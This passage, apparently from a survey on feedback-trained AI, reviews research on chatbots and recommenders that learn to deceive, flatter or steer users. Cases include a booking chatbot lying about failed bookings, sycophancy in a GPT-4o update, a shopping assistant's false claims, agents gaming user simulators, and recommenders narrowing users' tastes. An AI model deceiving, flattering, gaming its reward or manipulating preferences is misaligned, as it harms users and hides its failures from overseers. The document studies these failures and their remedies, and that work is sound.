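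The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried giving the filter a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected replies as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from exploiting model error by lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer people more subtly by discouraging them from travelling.

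Reading the chatbot's reasoning wouldn't necessarily help either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to think before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

A short planning horizon removed the reminder app's incentive to steer, but it offered little protection here. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, which was long enough for the chatbot to persuade someone and benefit from the next rating. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get noticeably worse.

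The experiments show what training can do if some people reward such behaviour, but not how many real people would, because all of these users were simulated. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had been trained partly on ratings from real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing it on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy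 in GPT‑4o*, so if 2% of them were gameable, that would be 10 million people.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The weights in a combined reward can cause such a shift quite suddenly. Suppose a flattering answer loses 2 points on the main signal and gains 3 from user ratings, and the ratings have a weight of w. Flattery then pays when

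3w > 2(1 − w)

or when w is above 0.4. At a weight of 0.35 the main signal still wins, while at 0.45 training favours flattery. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights or separate the effects of the different changes, so it is a plausible explanation and not a measured one.

Users seemed to like the new version in small trials before release, but those trials had the same weakness as the reward because they also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and stated preferences. Although OpenAI's published guidelines had a section on avoiding flattery, its release process included no test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see a deployed model with goals so different from those its developer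 wanted.

This failure was mainly a case of exploiting model error. The reward treated approval as a sign that an answer had helped, but people sometimes approve of answers that don't help them. OpenAI also mentioned the risk of emotional over-reliance, which would involve steering if the chatbot made people more dependent and then received better ratings from them. Its account gives no evidence that this happened. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in part by the software developer Willison (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

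OpenAI promised to make tests for flattery part of its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. These changes add evidence from outside the rating system, which the earlier checks lacked.

### Asking again after the purchase

*RLHS* tackles short-term feedback by changing when people give it. Users who rate a shopping assistant right after the conversation have to guess how well the product will suit them, and the assistant can influence that guess. The paper calls this foresight. It proposes hindsight simulation instead, in which a language model predicts what the user would do next and what would happen, and the evaluator sees the predicted outcome before rating the assistant.

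Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying the wrong television has a value of −1, buying nothing has a value of 0, and buying the cheapest suitable one would have a value of 1. If the assistant convinces the customer that there is a 90% chance that a certain model has 8K, the purchase seems to be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An immediate rating therefore scores the lie at 0.8 and an honest answer that leads to no purchase at 0. Once the customer knows the outcome, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0. In the experiments, training on immediate ratings produced this kind of lie, and simulated customers became more satisfied as their real results got worse. This is another case of exploiting model error, because the reward uses satisfaction as a proxy for a good purchase, which the customer hasn't made.

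The researchers then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight, on 200 people who had to find products that met given requirements. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings changed to 2.65 and 3.71. Regret, measured by whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. The average true value was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second.

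These differences are large and come from real people, although the purchases were imaginary and the assistants' replies were generated in advance. The first ratings were nearly equal, so a company that compared the two assistants by immediate satisfaction, as OpenAI largely did in its user trials, would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

During training, however, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customer, predicted the outcome and gave the rating. The paper argues that the model's errors do little harm because they don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. This is true for a given purchase, but the assistant still influences which purchase the customer makes. If the model wrongly predicted that one brand never breaks down, the assistant could exploit that error by recommending the brand to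 earn better ratings.

The evaluator's feedback also depends on what the evaluator learns. In the human study, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but the paper's measure of true value also includes the price. Someone who pays $400 when a suitable product costs $200 gets a value of 0.5, yet may be happy with the purchase in hindsight.

Hindsight protects users less against having their preferences steered than against false claims. A buyer can later discover that a claim about a television was false, but if an assistant gradually gives someone a taste for expensive electronics, that person will judge the purchase by their new taste. Penalties for changing people's preferences are meant to address this.

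### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users are convenient because nobody gets hurt and training can use thousands of them, but several studies from 2026 show that simulated users are much easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while the human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

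The simulators were too polite and gave too much information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. The customer-service agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1, for example, rated its replies as far more human-like. Giving a simulator these findings made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks.

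More capable models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically. *OdysSim* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest simulators because they stayed helpful and agreeable. An 8-billion-parameter model built to simulate people reacted to the agent almost as real users did.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how this gap affects training. They trained the same small assistant with different simulators, keeping everything else constant. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had written to chatbots. The first two rows below give scores out of 100, and the last gives the share of comparisons each trained assistant won against the original in tests with real people.

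| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Real people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with the same role-player and by 12 points with the more realistic simulator. It brought no measurable improvement with real people in a study where 283 participants compared the assistants on writing tasks. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't significantly help on a benchmark of real requests, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

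CollabLLM also used a role-player, yet people preferred the resulting assistant. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different assistants and rewards, and CollabLLM's reward compared results with reference answers. But Suh and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt improvements measured only with the simulator used in training, including RLVER's.

An assistant can fail with real people because it never practised with difficult users, or because it learned tricks that work only on the simulator. Suh and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations. *LOGIGEN* (2026) gives more direct evidence of tricks. It trained agents with two versions of a simulator, one with very predictable wording and one with more varied wording. The agent trained with the predictable version earned higher rewards and learned faster, but its true competence declined.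 The paper calls this "user-simulator hacking" and suggests that the agent found phrases that reliably drew favourable responses. With no real person to steer, the agent was exploiting only the simulator's errors. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of a similar weakness in simulators that agree with a chatbot's mistakes, and proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users.

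More varied and realistic simulators seem to help. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulators, though this test didn't involve people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used an automated search to find personas that make simulated customers behave more like real ones, such as a distracted commuter who answers one question at a time. Human judges took these customers for real people 80% of the time, the same rate as for actual people.

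The researchers then fine-tuned one agent on conversations with ordinary simulated customers and another on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the first 29.5%. If each agent had about half of the chats, this difference is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The drop in unwanted actions, from 18.6% with the first agent to 10.2% with the second, is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference.

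Making a simulator more realistic leaves fewer errors to exploit, but its effect on whether assistants learn to steer users depends on where the reward comes from. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulator only wrote the user's messages, and separate language models, given the user's goal, scored the conversation. An assistant that charmed a gullible simulated user would gain nothing unless those models also scored it well. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead takes the reward from the simulator's own internal signal. Assistants trained this way did better than those scored by an outside judge, and training needed much less computing power. But a simulator accurate enough to include the 2% of users who reward harmful encouragement would also reward an assistant for finding them.

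## A recommender penalised for changing its users' preferences

A model that predicts how people change can help a system steer them, but it can also help a designer predict where the system would steer them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) put a model to this second use for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products people see. Their recommender earns reward for engagement and loses some when users' tastes move away from a baseline the designer considers safe.

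Some user tastes yield more reward for a recommender than others. There may be more content to satisfy them, or people who hold them may click more reliably. A recommender that plans many steps ahead can therefore increase its reward by first making its users easier to please.

### Forecasting tastes under a new recommender

In the 2022 model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, u_t, and each item x is a list of the same length. An item's value to the user is u_t·x, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up. At each step the recommender shows a short list of items, and the user picks one with a probability that grows with exp(β·u_t·x). This choice rule is close to the noisily rational model that robots use to predict people.

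A platform records the lists it shows and the choices users make, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on past interactions to estimate, from a user's history, how likely each set of current preferences is. The choice formula turns that estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick next, and training brings the predictions closer to users' actual choices. To predict well, the network has to learn how preferences change.

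A designer can then test a new recommender before anyone uses it. The recommender chooses a list for a simulated user, the network and the choice formula produce a pick, and the program adds the list and the pick to the history and repeats. Many such runs forecast how users' preferences would change. The forecast's accuracy depends on the old data covering a wide variety of recommenders, because the new one will create histories that the network has never seen.

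### Charging for the shift

A designer can't tell from a forecast which preference changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, instead of defining bad ones. Their two baselines are the user's initial preferences and the path those preferences would take if the recommender chose items at random. Ideally, they would have used the preferences people would develop if they could see and take in everything on offer, but nobody can collect that data.

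The distance from a baseline is

D = Σ (u_t·x_t − u_t^safe·x_t)

where x_t is the item the user picks at step t, u_t is what the user's preferences have become, and u_t^safe is what they would be on the baseline. The reward is engagement minus a weighted distance for each baseline. In the experiments, this amounted to valuing every pick three times, by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences and by their preferences under a random feed, and giving the three values equal weight.

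Suppose a woman likes football and cooking equally, and a system must choose one feed for the next ten weeks. A mixed feed brings 6 points of engagement a week. A football-only feed brings 4 in the first week, because she misses the cooking, but it ends her interest in cooking and brings 9 a week from then on. Assume that a random feed would not change her tastes, so both baselines give the same numbers.

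| Over ten weeks | Mixed feed | Football only |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 60 | 85 |
| Same feed valued by her original tastes | 60 | 40 |
| Charge (two thirds of the difference) | 0 | 30 |
| Reward with the penalty | 60 | 55 |

The penalty makes the system keep the feed mixed instead of narrowing the user's tastes. With a penalty below 25 points, football would still score higher than the mixed feed.

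The penalty also doesn't always stop the system from changing her tastes. If she had been just as happy with only football from the start, at 6 points a week, the football feed would score 87 for engagement and 60 by her original tastes. The penalty would be 18 and the reward 69, so the system would still end her interest in cooking. The formula measures how much less her earlier self would have valued the recommendations, which can be zero even when her tastes have changed greatly.

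### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. These preferences started near 130 degrees, but users' choices were more predictable when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift them there. The network learned from 7,500 sequences of ten choices each. The table shows average totals for recommenders trained and scored with the simulation's true rules.

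| Recommender | Valued by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty drove users' tastes into one narrow range. It earned the most engagement, but with recommendations that were worthless when judged by the users' original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, though less strongly.

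The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper describes. The penalised recommender's picks also suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones, so users' preferences had still changed to some extent.

A real platform would have to train and score its recommender with the learned network. With this training, the penalised recommender reached a true total of 15.52 across the three values, and the unpenalised one reached 3.36. The network ranked them correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17 because it missed much of the harm. A recommender could learn to exploit such errors, but that didn't happen here, as the network slightly underestimated the penalised recommender's total. However, Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender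 would benefit from shifting preferences, and they left out beliefs about the world, which also affect real people's tastes.

### Whose preferences count?

Using initial preferences as a baseline gives weight to the preferences of a person who, in a sense, no longer exists. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant's goal is her future satisfaction, its best plan may be to soothe her worries about her health until she is content with her diet. She would then approve of a result that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

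The paper models such cases as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which adds a cognitive state θ to the usual states and actions. θ covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects a person's judgement. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s') for taking action a in state s and reaching state s'. Each reward function applies to every transition, including those that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. If no policy is best under the reward functions of all the cognitive states the person could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*. Treating θ as part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer still has to choose which cognitive states' rewards to add up.

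In one such case, exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues adapt another from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet he will hate the life and rate every further step at −10. In a third example, clickbait raises engagement today but makes users lose faith in the recommendations later.

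The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Converts Bob, because the believer's high ratings soon outweigh the first low one |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step, because his first low rating never counts |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
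| Natural-shifts reward | The selves who would have existed without the system | Can't help people improve on their natural path, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the system may not alter how θ develops | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step at a time | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks as correct | Someone has to pick, and pursuing that self's wishes can still turn the person into someone else |
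| ParetoUD | All selves, each with a veto | Often permits only doing nothing |

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among such policies, ParetoUD selects one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This allows welcome influence, such as teaching someone a skill that all their selves value. In Bob's case, though, only doing nothing qualifies, and the paper suggests this may be a reason not to build the system.

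Real-time reward is the objective closest to what recommenders pursue when they maximise long-term engagement, and a theorem shows that its incentive to change the user is general. Suppose a person has two possible selves and can change from the first to the second but not back, and the system controls when this happens. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a planner with a long enough horizon will always cause the change. In the football example, two weeks are enough, because 4 + 9 is more than 6 + 6. A one-week horizon would protect her, but planning only one step ahead also makes clickbait attractive.

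The 2022 penalty combines the real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward objectives from the table, using a random feed to represent the absence of a recommender. Combining them limits the damage when one of them is badly wrong. But with equal weights, the two objectives based on hypothetical versions of the user can together outweigh the one based on the person using the app, and the formula doesn't distinguish changes caused by manipulation from those caused by growing up.

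Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective can settle the matter. They take some comfort in how people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Engagement without enjoyment

All of this assumes that a platform can tell what its users like now. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform can get this wrong even if tastes never change and it wants only to make people happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

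Their model gives each user two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and with probability p an item appeals to it so much that the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise system 2, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness". The expected session length and the expected benefit to system 2 are

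length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted and the second covers those consumed after it had had enough. If the benefit would be negative, system 2 never opens the app and both quantities are zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
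|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

As a platform tries increasingly moreish content, its sessions double in length and then vanish as users quit "cold turkey". But longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If the platform leaves p at 0 and raises q to 8/9 with more interesting content, sessions again last nine items, but the benefit is 9 instead of 1. Session length alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Moreishness isn't always bad either, because content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable, in which case benefit and engagement rise together for a while before diverging.

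The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the real ones, which makes them a privileged reward in the terms of the table above. It also exposes a weakness in the preference-shift penalty, which relies on a network that infers preferences from what people pick. If someone picks gossip on impulse from the first day, the network infers a preference for gossip, and the penalty then protects that preference as part of the baseline. Inferring what people want from biased choices is a separate problem, but a platform can also ask them.

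### Asking users what they want to see

People's survey answers differ from their clicks. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected about 20 tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Half came from the platform's engagement-based feed, and half were the most recent posts by accounts the user followed. Users slightly preferred the engagement-based tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked the political tweets among them less than the political tweets among the recent posts (by 0.18). The engagement-based tweets also expressed more anger and left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

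The researchers then re-ranked the tweets shown to each person by whether that person wanted more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. They calculated this from a small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so the results might differ in a live feed with more tweets to choose from.

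*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The news feeds young adults put together for themselves had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did.

Meta has tested using survey answers in its live ranking of Facebook Reels. According to its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, trains a model to predict the answers, and modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. So stated preferences and engagement needn't conflict, at least when survey answers only adjust a ranking that still depends mainly on engagement.

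When a recommender uses predicted survey answers to rank posts, the wording of the survey question determines what it optimises for. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. In a 14-day test, ranking with predicted answers raised sessions per user by 0.03% and cut "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish any longer-term value to users. The question asks people to predict their behaviour, so someone who expects to return but wishes they wouldn't can truthfully answer "very likely".

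Another approach is to have people choose their sources deliberately. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large Facebook experiment in which a simple prompt to make an active choice lastingly reduced the partisan slant of the news sources people followed. The experiment's interventions also brought those sources closer to what people said they wanted.

The largest field test ranked posts by social aims instead of by each user's wishes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. They compared five new rankings with the platforms' own in a sample of 9,386 people. One ranking promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted toxic ones, while another added news from credible sources.

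On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Well-being didn't measurably change. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged political stereotypes. The extension changed feeds only on desktop computers, not phones, which probably weakened all of these effects.

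### Who sets the baseline?

A feed can change what people believe, so the choice of baseline has political consequences. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects.

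If X added a preference-shift penalty, it would have to choose a baseline. A penalty measured against the chronological feed would attribute that conservative shift to the algorithm and discourage it. A penalty measured against each user's opinions on the day it took effect would discourage reversing any changes the algorithm had already made. Neither baseline is neutral, but a company could present either as a technical setting.

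There is also no untouched feed to use as a baseline. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so over time it shapes their chronological feed too. A random feed draws on whatever the platform holds, which the algorithm also influences because creators produce more of what it promotes. In the 2022 simulation, the random recommender also shifted users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the engagement-maximising recommenders.

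Users could make some of these decisions themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds that re-rank posts using weights from a survey of the user's values, although the posts still come from the platform's engagement feed. *Bonsai* (2025) lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. With either method, a penalty could use a baseline that the user has chosen and can revise.

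Such a baseline would work better if people could also say which changes they welcome. Someone who wants to learn to enjoy opera could exempt that change from the penalty while keeping the penalty for being drawn into gambling videos. The 2024 framework has no direct way to express such wishes, because its reward functions rate events, not changes in the person. Someone who lifts the penalty on gambling videos after an evening of watching them may be doing so because of the change it was meant to prevent, so a platform could wait a few days and ask again before applying the new setting.

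## Inferring what a biased person wants

A recommender that treats every click as a preference will credit a user with a taste for gossip they only give in to. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to work out what people want from what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with recorded behaviour and searching for a reward function that explains it. This requires a human model that predicts how a person with any given reward function would behave. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, in which people choose better actions more often. In the Bayesian version, the program weighs each candidate reward R by

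P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) · P(R)

The human model supplies the first factor on the right, and P(R) is how plausible R was beforehand.

According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in a 2000 paper that inferring rewards could help to model how humans and animals learn, and could give an artificial agent something to pursue. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) point out that the two main uses of inverse reinforcement learning today place different demands on the inferred reward. A robot that only has to imitate a driver who is parking can use a reward that is wrong about the driver's motives, as long as the car ends up in the space, but an assistant that will make decisions on the driver's behalf needs to know those motives.

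### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Suppose a woman always picks cake over salad. She may love cake and choose sensibly. She may hate cake and mistakenly pick the worse option every time. Or she may have no preference and pick cake automatically.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation still has to find a pair (p, R) that produces this behaviour. Three such pairs always exist:

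| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Perfectly mistaken cake-hater | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| No preference | Does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Watching her in more restaurants doesn't help. If she orders salad when she eats with her doctor, the first reward function gives 1 to salad in that situation, the second gives it −1, and the third pair fits as before.

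A common way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the woman's behaviour can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three pairs in the table need only a program for her behaviour and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as possible. A realistic account of her would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is. It would also be about as simple as its mirror image, in which she wants the opposite and acts against what she wants.

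The proof applies only to "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. The researchers conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and support this with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem.

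### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. For example, almost anyone would say the woman loves cake.

One approach is to assume that people are fairly competent at familiar tasks, which would rule out the possibility that someone who always chooses cake hates it and is mistaken every time. Another approach is to study people whose goals are already known, learn what mistakes they make, and assume that they make the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere.

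An observer might also be able to infer what a person wants from how they reach a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but the two rewards are exact opposites. If her decision procedure computes the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. This works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

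Asking her what she wants also requires assumptions, because her answer is itself behaviour. The observer has to assume that she knows what she wants and is willing to say it, which is safe to assume about cake but less so about an addiction. The theorem rules out learning what people want without any assumptions about them, but it does not specify how detailed or accurate those assumptions have to be.

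### Doughnuts and deadlines

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added two weaknesses to the human model, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. To represent the inconsistency, the model divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, their values are 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

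The model simulates people walking around a small town looking for lunch. A *naive* person heads for a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and gives in to the temptation to stop there instead. A *sophisticated* person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program infers preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness together, so it can also allow for the possibility that someone walked to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

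In one test, the person ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, while a version that assumed the person was consistent over time inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% chose the café as the person's preference, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of single walks, and rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. They can't show that either are correct, because nobody knows what a fictional walker really wants.

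A 2017 essay by Steinhardt and Evans shows what can happen when the human model leaves out procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. One program models her as noisily rational, which implies that she would do the work at once or never, apart from random lapses. After six days, this program assigns a very high probability to finishing mattering less to Alice than avoiding the work, so an assistant using it might cancel the project. When she finishes on the last day, the program attributes her whole history to randomness, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A program that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

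A model can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their behavior correctly on 99% of days. A model with the correct goal but a slightly wrong idea of how the work leads to it might be right on only 98%. If the program selects models by predictive accuracy, it will choose the first model, which has the wrong goal.

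### Learning the bias from data

Since psychologists have documented many biases, a designer might prefer a program that learns them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids containing seven rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of simulated people: rational people, naive procrastinators, sophisticated procrastinators, and people who were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind also had a version that acted more randomly.

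The researchers used a neural network as the planner and trained it in two ways. In the first, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, which used no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a rational person, then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that a robot would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function.

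| Human model | Rational person | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes rationality | 87.3 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Network, starts from rationality and adjusts | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-rationality | 98.1 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias helps, but the neural network's errors far outweigh the benefit. They based this on the results for the rational person, for whom the exact planner scored over 98%. The full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner beat the network trained on known rewards for all six people who acted without randomness, including the biased ones, but lost for five of the six who acted more randomly. For two of those, it earned less than 9%. In this test, a wrong assumption about randomness hurt performance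 far more than ignoring procrastination did.

The study also demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the second network didn't start out imitating a rational person, it earned only 2.6% of the available reward. Nothing in the data showed whether people were pursuing a reward or avoiding it.

### When a bias gives people away

Rational behaviour can reveal less about what a person wants than irrational behaviour does. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars in every case. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little, but swerved off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. For an observer with the correct model of the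 driver, watching the far-sighted driver removed almost none of the uncertainty about the four reward functions, while watching the short-sighted driver removed half of it.

In simulations of 20 small random decision problems, every type of bias except one based on prospect theory was, at some strength, more informative than full rationality. The comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, so it shows that biases can be informative, not that people's real biases are.

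The benefit also depends on the observer having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisily rational, the inferences were sometimes worse than the initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small nearby reward because they never considered a larger one further away. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

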